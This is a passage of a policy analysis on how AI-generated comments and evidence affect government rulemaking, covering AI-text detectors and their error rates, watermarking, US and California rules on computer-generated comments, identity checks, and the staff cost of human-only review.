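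### What human analysts filter out

There is a good case that analysts filter out a lot of the framing they read. They often know their field, expect commenters to exaggerate, and have seen the usual arguments many times. Love's citations without changes and the 2.6% uptake rate for comments that agencies disagreed with both suggest that staff can read an argument and reject it. The number of comments doesn't seem to sway them much either. Tran and colleagues left campaign letters out of their analysis because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Officials can also filter out crude automation, as the UK health department did when it removed the automated vaping responses.

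Opponents do some of the filtering for analysts, partly because the two sides tend to bring different evidence. Tran and colleagues also cite a study by Furnas and colleagues of congressional committees and think tanks, which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited were cited on both parties' sides. An official who reads both sides therefore sees much more research than either side supplies. That advantage would shrink if both sides relied on the same few chatbots to find research.

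The duty to give reasons also helps. An analyst who has to explain why the agency used a particular cost figure will normally want to know where it came from, and may catch a made-up or badly sourced figure at that point. Economists, lawyers and White House reviewers then read the explanation. After that, a company or charity that dislikes the rule can hire lawyers to look for weak points and ask a court to set the rule aside.

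These checks work much better on some kinds of AI material than on others. An analyst can check a false statement, an opponent can attack it, and a judge can quote it. A one-sided argument is harder to catch, but an opponent can still answer it.

### What nobody mentions

An omission leaves the filters with very little to work on. The agency's duty to respond applies to points that commenters have raised. Opponents can correct what the other side said, but they won't supply a missing option if it hasn't occurred to them either. US courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody made during the comment period, so a gap shared by every submission can shield a rule from the very challenge that would have exposed it. (A court can still fault an agency for ignoring an important aspect of the problem, and sometimes does, but somebody has to think of the aspect first.)

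Expertise is the main defence left. In the earlier example of 20 commenters and one objection, the chance that nobody raised it was about 1% if they thought independently and 80% if they all used the same chatbot's list. If an analyst and a reviewer each have a 50% chance of thinking of the objection unprompted, the chance that it never comes up falls to about 0.3% in the first case and 20% in the second. The two officials help a lot, but they can't make up for a docket in which everybody had the same blind spot. These numbers are illustrative too, and the 50% is probably generous for AI rules, where agencies have few precedents and few staff with long experience of the subject.

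The same arithmetic provides the best defence of human-only analysis against the charge that it merely relays AI framing. If the analyst had also asked the chatbot, she would probably have got the same list as the commenters, and her 50% chance would have dropped towards zero. An analyst who reasons without a model is a partly independent source, which is more valuable when the other sources in the docket are correlated. She becomes less independent if she reads the submissions and search summaries before working out what she thinks the issues are.

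Researchers could measure how much the range of options and objections that analysts consider shrinks. They could give two groups of regulatory staff the same proposed rule and the same number of submissions, using arguments researched by people for one group and arguments supplied by a model for the other. Each person would then list the options and objections that the agency ought to consider, and the researchers would count those missing from the lists. The experiment would need perhaps a hundred officials for an afternoon. No such experiment seems to have been published.

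## Detecting AI-written material

An analyst who knew which submissions came from chatbots could give less weight to agreement among them. AI-text detectors might supply that information. According to the publication Indicator, a 2023 paper tested 14 of them and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". The best detectors now almost never flag human writing, but they miss much more text from some models than from others, and a flag is easy to misinterpret.

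### How a trained detector works

Pangram is a neural network that learned to detect AI writing from pairs of human and AI texts. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how their company, Pangram Labs, trained it. They started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021. For some of these, they had a language model write a "mirror", a text on the same subject. For example, the model might generate a title for a human essay and then write its own essay with that title. Because both texts in a pair have the same subject, the network has to learn how the writing differs.

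They then ran the partly trained network on more of the human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, had models write mirrors of those too, and trained the network again. This concentrates the training on human writing that resembles a model's, which is probably the main reason Pangram so rarely flags human work as AI-written.

GPTZero, a rival product, relies on how predictable the words are, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. This method can mistakenly flag famous human texts as AI-written, because a model trained on many copies of a text can predict nearly every word of it. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example.

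Pangram splits documents of more than 400 words into overlapping windows. Suppose each window is 400 words long and a new one starts every 200 words. A 1,000-word comment then has four windows, and an AI-written paragraph at words 401 to 600 falls into two of them. Pangram combines the window scores into one figure for the whole document. A score of 0.35, like that of the Embratel satellite filing, means roughly that a third of the text looks AI-written, or that a model lightly edited more than a third. It doesn't mean there is a 35% chance that a model wrote the document.

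Each extra window adds another chance of error. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human windows at random, a human-written filing with 100 windows would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. One flagged window in a fifty-page submission is therefore very weak evidence of AI writing.

### How accurate detectors are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, from news articles to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages by four language models. Epoch AI later used 500-word passages by 99 well-known writers, along with AI versions. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and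 colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public datasets. All four tests included the detector Pangram.

| Test | Human texts Pangram flagged | AI texts Pangram missed | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2%, depending on genre and model | University of Chicago researchers, with money from the university and a Google Cloud programme |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 from a plain prompt, 30 of 297 that imitated an author | Epoch AI |
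| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model | Researchers at two Japanese institutions |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% of fully AI text | Mostly university researchers, plus one from Pangram Labs and one from Google DeepMind |

Jabarian and Imas slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy because they chose the best cut-off score for each genre using the same texts they tested. An agency wouldn't know that cut-off in advance. Pangram still did very well with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, flagging no human text and missing 1.3% to 2.7% of AI text. The choice of detector matters a lot, since a free open-source one flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, even at its best cut-off.

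Small tests can't establish a very low error rate. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without a mistake, but a detector with a false positive rate of about 1.5% could still classify all 200 human texts correctly.

In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth withdrew his claim that detection only works for whole populations of texts, after speaking to independent computer scientists. He now accepts that Pangram is accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models, but still doubts that detector companies' published error rates apply in real use.

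People can learn to spot AI text too. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, whose title calls people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks "accurate and robust detectors". If that skill comes from regular use, an office that bans chatbots may have fewer people who can recognise chatbot prose.

General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well overall for less than a tenth of Pangram's price. A human-only office would have to decide whether either kind of tool breaks its rule, since Pangram is also an AI system. General-purpose models also carry a privacy risk. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 often identified the person who had written a text, and it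 did so for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. An official who pasted an anonymous comment from a company's employee into such a model might expose the author.

### Where they fail

Short text is harder to classify. On human-written passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It also missed 22% of very short news passages by Claude Opus 4, although that seems to be just two out of nine.

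Imitating a human author's style helps AI text evade detection more in technical writing than elsewhere. When Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detector Pangram missed 1% of the fiction and 25% of the scientific writing. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific pieces by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Long regulatory submissions are probably closer to scientific writing than to fiction.

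The evidence on "humanisers", tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection, is contradictory. When Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT, the detector Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while another detector, GPTZero, missed about half or more in most genres. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of AI rewrites of scientific abstracts remained detectable after humanising. The studies used different texts and were a year apart, and humanisers may have improved in that time.

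Early detectors often mistook the work of people writing in their second language for AI text. Emi and Spero report that Pangram had no false positives on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students or on 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and a false positive rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates. That suggests Pangram has largely fixed the problem, but these are the company's own results from 2024, and they cover unaided writing, whereas a second-language commenter today may well have used a chatbot to correct the English.

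A detector that works well on existing models can fail on a new one. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on text from each company's earlier models and tested them on human research rewritten by the company's next model. In most tests the detectors still caught over 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models. Pangram did well on GPT-5 but missed 319 of 400 Muse Glimmer rewrites. Pangram Labs has since retired the version they tested, and a newer one may do better. Pangram may also catch more of Muse Glimmer's output when the model writes from scratch instead of rewriting human work.

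Using several detectors doesn't solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly all the AI rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged only about 1% of them.

### What a flag means

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and runs a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. The probability that a flagged comment is AI-generated depends heavily on how many of the 10,000 are.

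| | 1% AI-generated | 30% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated comments | 100 | 3,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 2,850 |
| False flags | 99 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 98% |
| AI-generated comments missed | 5 | 150 |

In the first docket, a flagged comment is about as likely to be human as AI-generated, so an analyst can't conclude anything about its author. The analyst can be fairly sure that an unflagged comment is human, since only 5 of the 9,806 are AI-generated. In the second docket, a flag is nearly always right, so the analyst can reasonably treat the flagged comments as a largely AI-generated group, although 70 people would be wrongly included in it.

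People can easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a post by veryfineprint, who runs a romance book community, takes Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. In the first docket, that rate would produce about one false flag alongside the 95 correct ones, so the chance would be about 1 in 96, and if nobody had used AI, every flag would be wrong.

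A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted, but many more when "mixed" did as well. An agency that flags any trace of AI may therefore get much less accurate results than the published tests report.

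### Estimating the share in a docket

An analyst doesn't normally know the AI share in advance but can estimate it. If *s* is the share of AI texts that the detector catches and *e* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then the flagged share *f* of a docket with an AI share *π* is

*f* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*e*, so *π* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

In the first docket, *f* is 1.94%, and the formula gives the correct answer of 1%. Half the flags are wrong, but the formula uses only the number of errors, not which comments they affect. A detector can therefore estimate the share of AI-written comments in a whole collection fairly well and still be too unreliable for accusing one person.

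The estimate's accuracy depends on the error rates used to calculate it. If the true false positive rate might be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the estimate for the first docket ranges from 1.5% down to 0.5%. The same uncertainty moves the estimate for the second docket by less than one percentage point. Missed AI text is the bigger danger there. If 30% of the comments were AI-written, all with a model that the detector catches only 20% of the time, it would flag 6.7% of all comments. An analyst who assumed a 95% catch rate would then estimate the AI share at 6%.

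An agency can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on the agency's own dockets from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues did this with old web pages and found that false positive rates varied by type of site. The open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars, another detector, on government and university pages but more on commercial ones. The share of AI text a detector catches is harder to measure, because the agency would have to generate comments with each current model. This share also varies by language. Binoculars caught only 15% of non-English AI text, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English.

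### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that software can recognise later. The transparency rules in Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code on the subject, according to the Indian Express article *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* Google and OpenAI already watermark images, and Anthropic has announced that it will watermark text. New Claude models will watermark any text longer than about 150 words, and Anthropic plans to extend this to older models.

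Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, explains that Claude's watermark is embedded in "low-stakes" choices between words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally uses a random number to pick one. The watermark influences this choice so that the chosen words form a pattern.

In a simplified version of watermarking, a secret key divides the possible words into two halves each time the model chooses a word, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text would contain favoured words about 50% of the time, and watermarked text perhaps 60%. Over 1,000 choices, that means 600 favoured words instead of about 500, which would almost never happen by chance. Over 50 choices, it means 30 instead of 25, which ordinary text would match or exceed about one time in ten, so the watermark can't be detected reliably in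 a short comment.

A Claude watermark shows only that Claude may have processed the text. Business Standard's *Claude AI Watermark* gives the example of someone who wrote a text and had Claude proofread or translate it. The lack of a watermark proves even less, since heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove it, and the author may have used an older model. A campaign could also run an open model without a watermark on its own computers. Because Claude's watermark doesn't identify the user, it couldn't show that 500 comments came from one account.

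Officials also need a way to read the mark. Anthropic had not published a detection tool when it announced the scheme, according to Southern's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (2026). The company said in August that one would follow in the coming months.

### Other signals

The other available clues are narrower than a detector score, and often more useful.

| Signal | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
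|---|---|---|
| No database or library search finds a cited work | The agency can't rely on that reference | Whether a model or a person made it up |
| A link carries a chatbot's tag | A chatbot supplied the link | Who wrote the text, and whether anyone read the page |
| Many responses arrive quickly from a few internet addresses | A program probably submitted them | Whether a language model wrote them |
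| The named sender denies sending the comment | Someone may have misused the name | Who wrote it, and how many others are false |

An agency worried about inflated comment counts would learn more from contacting a random sample of senders than from any detector. If it reached 60 senders and all 60 confirmed their comments, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of senders had been signed up without their knowledge. Getting answers is difficult, though. When the South Coast air district contacted 172 people, only 5 replied.

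### Wording and ideas

The biggest limitation of detectors is that they mostly measure wording. They may flag text that a chatbot wrote from a fisherman's own facts, but they will normally pass a policy director's own write-up of studies that a chatbot chose.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* measured how often light editing by a model triggers a flag. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human abstracts from 2013–2015, but it flagged 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. The flags were correct in that a model had worked on the text, but an official would be wrong to conclude that the argument came from a model.

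Researchers have started trying to detect AI-generated ideas separately from AI-written prose. The study by Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram correctly classified 96% of these stories as human prose, but that classification doesn't show where the ideas came from. When asked who had come up with the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 was right for 98% of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 for 64% and Gemini 4 Argon for 30%.

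The best of those results is impressive, but story writers can invent almost anything, which gives a model's habits many chances to appear. A comment on a proposed audit requirement will probably mention cost, scope and deadlines whether a person or a model came up with the ideas. Idea detection may still become useful for long policy submissions, but someone would first need to test it on them.

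### Does authorship matter?

There is a good case for officials to judge a comment on its content rather than its authorship, as US rulemaking law already encourages them to do. Companies have long paid lawyers to write their comments, and officials don't generally discount those comments for that reason. A rule against AI-written comments would mostly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, and would sometimes hurt people who hadn't used AI at all.

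Analysts can check legal and technical arguments without knowing where they came from, but they can't check personal testimony that way. A small-business owner's account of how fuel prices affected her deliveries is evidence only if she exists and the events happened. In the DOCKETBench test, GPT-5 wrote such an account for an invented owner, and careful reading would not have exposed it. The agency needs to know whether the person and the events are real. An AI detector can't establish that, because a real owner may have used a chatbot, and a person can write a false account without one.

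There are two other reasons not to judge submissions by their content alone. A commenter can now produce a plausible claim in seconds, but checking it takes an official as long as it ever did. Agreement between submissions is also weak evidence if the commenters asked similar chatbots, even when each submission is sound.

Detectors only partly help analysts tell whether comments share an origin. They would flag letters from fifteen people who independently reached the same view and then polished their writing with Claude, but not letters from fifteen lobbyists who took the same list of studies from Claude and wrote it up themselves. A high share of AI-written text is therefore a reason to look harder at where the repeated points came from, but not to throw out any particular comment.

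## Rules and working practices for keeping AI material out, and their cost

Legislators and advisory bodies have written several rules meant to get AI-written material labelled or to reduce the number of false comments, so that officials have less to check. Most of these rules concern who sends a comment, which is easier to establish than who wrote it or where its ideas came from.

### Advice to US agencies

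The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) contains the main federal advice, which the Conference adopted in June 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT came out. It defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substantive content came from software rather than from people. By that definition, the policy director who took every study from a chatbot may have sent a computer-generated comment, while the fisherman who supplied his own facts probably didn't. The definition is sensible, but detectors can't apply it.

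The Conference asks agencies, where feasible, to flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and to note in the docket that they have done so. If an agency relies on comments it knows are computer-generated, it should identify them in the final rule. People whose names appear on comments they never sent should be able to ask the agency to anonymise or remove those comments, even after the deadline. These recommendations are not binding, and an agency can disclose only the computer-generated comments it knows about.

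The Conference has now returned to the subject. In October 2026 it issued a request for comments, open until 28 December, to get the views of people who have commented on federal rules, according to National Law Review. The project description in Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026) explicitly covers AI and the contractors that agencies hire to process comments. The Conference's members are due to consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028. Until then, agencies have to rely on advice from a time when most machine-made comments were form letters with swapped phrases.

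### Why agencies can't discard AI-written comments

The Administrative Procedure Act lets "interested persons" submit "data, views, or arguments" and requires the agency to consider the "relevant matter presented". An agency can therefore label AI-written comments, group 500 versions of one letter, post a single example and answer them all together. But if it deletes the whole group, and one version contained a warning that the rule would force hospitals to switch off a diagnostic tool, the agency could lose in court for ignoring an important problem.

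The phrase "interested persons" might leave agencies some room to exclude AI-written comments. A program that writes and files comments with nobody behind it has no interests, and the Conference notes that computer-generated comments may raise a legal issue for this reason. But somebody usually told the program what to do, and the agency can't easily find out who. The Conference also assumes that agencies will sometimes rely on computer-generated comments, since it asks them to say when they do.

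Members of the Conference disagreed about the value of comments that express a view without giving evidence. In a statement published with the recommendations, Richard Pierce argued that bare statements of support or opposition have no value to an agency, and that the Conference should discourage mass comments. Nina Mendelson replied that many laws require agencies to weigh values as well as facts. She gave the example of the Coast Guard, which set up live-fire practice zones in the Great Lakes that it considered low-risk and later abandoned them. She thinks the Coast Guard would have learned of the public's resistance earlier if it had seriously sought comments.

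In Pierce's view, a flood of generated comments wastes time but shouldn't affect the decision. Mendelson thinks many real objections are a reason to investigate further, so an agency would need to know whether the objectors exist. She also thinks a commenter's identity can matter, as when a wheelchair user writes about a disability rule.

Labels can also undermine "the right to be taken seriously", which Corcoran (2023) lists among the purposes of notice and comment, alongside accuracy, accountability and democratic legitimacy. An official may skim a comment labelled "computer-generated", and the label will sometimes be wrong.

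### The bills in Congress

The House Oversight Committee's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) would turn some of the Conference's advice into law. Under the committee text, agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments, and could post one example of each with the number received. Each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments, but the text doesn't require a label for them.

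The bill's verification duty applies to the person who submits the comment, whoever wrote it. Someone who submits 800 words pasted from a chatbot would pass verification. The definition of a mass comment covers "substantively identical" letters, which could include reworded ones, but agencies would still have to find them. The bill also orders a study of how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are, which suggests that its drafters didn't have answers to these questions.

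The House passed the bill in May 2024, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Clay Higgins, but it did not become law. Higgins reintroduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9643. A committee voted 24–19 in its favour on 22 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026). The amendment offered at that meeting, U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), still describes mass comments as a vital part of the process.

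### California's new law

California has gone further with SB 1159. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate agreed to the final version 37–0. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the normal date for California bills signed in 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" and similar terms in the state's laws on rulemaking, public records, open meetings, environmental review and coastal planning. An AI agent therefore has no right of its own to comment or request records. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A separate section forbids knowingly using AI to falsely claim that a real person contacted a government agency.

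That section would cover a campaign that used a model to write letters in the names of people who never agreed to send them. Other laws might cover the same fraud committed with a mailing list and a template, but this one wouldn't. In the South Coast case, where the company denies that AI wrote the emails, prosecutors would first have to prove that the campaign used AI to misrepresent the senders.

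The law also lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. An earlier law requires AI developers to provide these tools, which cover audio, images and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). They might expose a faked speaker at an online hearing but wouldn't help with a written comment.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct participation and do little about fraud. The committee then proposed the express protection for people who use AI themselves. What counts as an ordinary volume is still unclear. The committee's analysis mentions Objector, a British service that uses AI to write objections to planning applications. A neighbour who used a similar service in California to oppose one building would be protected,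 but one who used it to oppose 40 a month might not be.

### Identity checks

Stronger checks stop more false comments but also put more people off.

| Check | What it establishes | Who has trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| A puzzle on the web form | Something that can solve the puzzle is submitting | Some disabled people |
| A link sent to the commenter's email address | Someone controls that address | People who miss the email or share an account |
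| A code sent to a phone | Someone controls that phone | People without their own phone, and some who fear being traced |
| A government identity document | The named person probably took part | People without documents, and anyone who needs anonymity |

Regulations.gov already uses a puzzle, Google's reCAPTCHA. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in 2024 that his staff were working on further checks. A puzzle won't stop people whom a campaign pays to click, and AI agents can solve some puzzles. Organisations can also submit comments in bulk through a separate channel, which a check on the web form doesn't cover. For bulk comments, the agency would do better to make the organiser keep proof that each person agreed.

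Suppose a docket has 9,000 genuine comments and 1,000 false ones, and an email check stops 90% of the false comments but also loses 8% of the genuine ones. The false share falls from 10% to about 1%, but the docket loses 720 real people's comments. These rates are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. If the docket had no false comments, the check would still lose the 720 genuine ones and bring no benefit.

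An agency could avoid most of the loss by reading every comment but counting only the confirmed ones. The total would exclude the 720 people, but the agency would still answer any argument they made. Asking people to confirm when they submit should also work much better than writing to them months later, as the South Coast district did.

Requiring commenters to provide an identity document would be a poor choice when the proposed rule is about AI. Some of the most useful commenters may be employees of AI developers who know about a safety problem and would lose their jobs if their employer saw their names.

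### Evidence to parliaments and reports from contractors

In the UK and Australia, deliberately misleading a parliamentary committee can be a contempt of parliament. This older safeguard does little about someone who carelessly submits a chatbot's invented study. Press accounts of the 39 Australian submissions with invented references don't mention any duty to declare AI use.

A committee could put a compulsory question on its submission form, as the UK health department did when it asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry. The committee would learn more by asking whether a person had opened every cited work and checked that it supports the text than by asking whether AI was used, because most organisations will soon answer yes to that. Staff could test the answer on three or four references, and an organisation that had wrongly said a person checked them all couldn't just blame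 the software.

The main proposal for US government contractors is a draft contract clause on protecting government data when contractors use language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published it in June 2026, as Edwards reports in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause* (2026). In August it was still a proposal, and the software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Neither article mentions a duty to disclose that AI wrote part of a report, so the clause would probably not have kept the invented book out of Deloitte's Australian report.

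Without waiting for a general rule, an agency can require in its contract for a study, for example, a list of the AI tools used, the data and code, and a copy of every source cited. The copies would be especially useful for catching invented sources, since the contractor would have no copy to supply.

### Before the docket opens

None of these rules would keep out a real study that a chatbot chose, so analysts need defences of their own. The easiest is probably to write down the questions a rule has to answer, and the options for answering them, before reading any submissions. For a proposed audit requirement, the options might include licensing, legal liability, government testing and no new rule. The analyst can then see which options no submission mentions. This is the most direct defence against tilted framing, but it does nothing about false evidence or false volume, and it can't supply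 an option the analyst hasn't thought of.

Two analysts can estimate how much they have missed if they make their lists separately. Suppose the first lists *a* options, the second lists *b*, and *c* appear on both. The second analyst found a fraction *c*/*a* of the first one's options. If she found the same fraction of all the options there are, the total is

*ab*/*c*.

If one list has 12 options, the other has 10, and 8 appear on both, the estimated total is 15. The two lists contain 14 options between them, so only about one is missing. If only 5 appear on both, the estimated total is 24 and the lists contain 17, so about seven are missing. In that case, the office should consult more people. Colleagues with similar training tend to overlook the same options, which makes the estimate too low.

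The Conference separately advises agencies on how to ask knowledgeable outsiders about alternatives before publishing a proposal. Consulting them would lengthen the list of alternatives, although some of them will get their suggestions from a chatbot.

### Searching and reading

Staff can turn off AI summaries in some search engines, or the office can choose a search engine that returns only links. Analysts then don't see a model's list of issues at the stage when it would influence them most, and they avoid summaries that describe invented studies as real. Software still ranks the links, and a growing share of the linked pages contain AI-written text.

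Analysts also benefit from reading the original study, statute or incident report before any summary of it. They will then notice if a submission has changed "was associated with" to "reduces". This practice deals with distorted evidence better than with missing evidence, because someone else may still have chosen which originals they read. It doesn't help if the original is itself a careless paper written by a model.

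### Tracing claims and recording where they came from

To trace a claim, an analyst finds the passage in the cited work and follows any further citations until she reaches the original measurement. If five submissions say that an audit costs $2 million and cite five different reports, but all five reports took the number from one preprint, she has only one estimate. Tracing thus deals with false evidence and with one kind of false agreement, in which a claim has far fewer independent sources than it appears to have. It does not reveal studies that nobody cited.

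For each important claim in the analysis, an analyst could record where she first met it, who made the original measurement, and whether AI is known to have produced or selected it. If a study is later found to be fake, the agency can use this provenance record to find every conclusion that relied on it. But the record doesn't remove any bias by itself, and it won't include an idea that the analyst picked up in a meeting and later took for her own.

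The Information Quality Assurance Act, which has passed the House but still needs the Senate's approval, would make part of this compulsory. It would require agencies to publish the critical factual information behind a new rule and cite every other source they used, according to the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access*. A list of sources would help outsiders check a rule, but it wouldn't show which ones a chatbot had found.

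### Getting evidence that isn't in the docket

Officials at a hearing can question a witness to find out whether she knows the studies that her submission left out. FedScoop reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which has to judge companies that bid for its contracts, asked vendors how it could tell "demonstrated hands-on capability" from polished AI text. Live questioning can help with this too, but it favours confident speakers, and a well-briefed lobbyist can rehearse a chatbot's arguments as easily as a person's.

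Inspections and compelled data reduce the agency's dependence on what people choose to send. An inspector can watch a developer run its safety tests, and an agency with the legal power can demand the raw results and incident logs. Both protect well against false evidence and counter some slanted framing, since a company can't leave out a failed test if the agency demands all the results. But the company still decides which tests to run and what to log, and its own models may write the logs.

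Requiring companies to provide data also takes time. A US agency that sends the same questions to ten or more companies normally needs approval from the White House budget office, after public notices of 60 and then 30 days.

Finally, an agency can commission a study on a question that everyone else has ignored. This is the best remedy for missing evidence, but usually the slowest and most expensive. The contractor may itself use AI, so the contract terms matter.

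### The cost for one docket

Few published figures show how much staff time comment review takes. Revesz reports that one agency used grouping software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, but he does not report staff hours. If each comment took two minutes to read, that would cut the reading time from 10,000 hours to 1,000. The saving depends on comments repeating the same wording, so a campaign that used a model to vary its letters could remove much of that saving.

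The next table estimates the work that the practices above would add for one proposed rule on AI audits. Every number in it is an assumption, including the 500 citations left after staff remove duplicates and the 150 of those that lead to a work that took its claim from another source. The table excludes the time spent reading comments, which staff would have to do anyway.

| Task | Assumed work | Hours |
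|---|---|---|
| List questions and options before the docket opens | 3 people × 6 hours | 18 |
| Confirm that each cited work exists | 500 × 3 minutes | 25 |
| Check that it supports the claim | 500 × 15 minutes | 125 |
| Follow second-hand claims to their first source | 150 × 40 minutes | 100 |
| Record the provenance of claims used | 200 × 6 minutes | 20 |
| Prepare and hold two days of hearings | 5 people × 40 hours | 200 |
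| Request and analyse data from companies | 8 companies × 40 hours | 320 |
| Total | | 808 |

At $100 an hour for pay and overheads, this comes to about $81,000. Three analysts each spending 30 hours a week on it would need nine weeks. If checking that a work supports the claim took 45 minutes instead of 15, the total would be 1,058 hours, or nearly 12 weeks.

The price of a commissioned study varies too much to include. The Administrative Conference will pay consultants at most $25,000 for its report on comment processing, while Australia paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for one review.

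Confirming that cited works exist is worth the time. If the submissions contained invented references at the rate found on SSRN, about one in 52, staff would find around ten, or one for every two and a half hours of checking. Tracing all 500 citations is harder to justify. If the agency plans to rely on only 80 of them, it could check and trace those and only confirm that the other 420 exist. Under the same assumptions, this would cut tracing from 250 hours to 61, and the whole programme from 808 hours to 619.

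With this shortcut, the analyst decides which 80 claims matter after reading all the submissions, so misleading claims she hasn't checked may already have influenced her choice. Her list from before the docket opened offers some protection, because she can also trace claims relevant to options the submissions neglect.

### Is a slow, impure check worth having?

A sceptic could accept all these practices and still think that human-only analysis is a mistake. No agency can make its sources free of AI. During the nine extra weeks, the harm that the rule was meant to prevent continues, and because developers release new models every few months, the finished rule may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. An AI-assisted team could read the same docket in days and perhaps catch errors that tired people miss.

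The objection about speed is strong, but it applies to some tasks more than others. Staff can list their options before the docket opens and hold hearings during the comment period, so not all of the 808 hours delay the rule. Rushing can also lose time if a court throws out the rule because of errors. Still, careful AI-assisted work need not be as hasty as the Department of Transportation's 20-minute drafts, and in an emergency an agency may have to do without a separate human analysis.

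Impurity matters less if the purpose is to check an AI-assisted analysis. Suppose two teams each have a probability *p* of missing a serious problem, and their misses have correlation *r*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If each team has a 20% chance of missing the problem (*p* = 20%), two fully independent teams both miss it 4% of the time. If the human team has absorbed enough AI framing to raise the correlation between the teams' misses to 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time, which is three times the rate under full independence but still well below the 20% for one team alone. With a second AI-assisted team using the same model, the correlation might be 0.9, which would reduce the miss rate only to about 18%.

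People who work without AI may also be worse at spotting problems. If the human team misses 40% of them and the correlation is still 0.5, 18% of problems get past both teams, so the check adds very little. A human-only team therefore needs to be both reasonably good and reasonably independent. These numbers are illustrative and don't show whether real teams are either.

The calculation also depends on somebody acting when the teams disagree. A manager who always sides with the faster analysis gets no benefit from the slower one. An agency could manage a proper comparison for a few major AI rules a year, with the AI-assisted team starting first so that work on the rule isn't held up. The human team should finish its own list of options and its provisional conclusions before it sees the other team's draft, because its agreement would be much weaker evidence afterwards.
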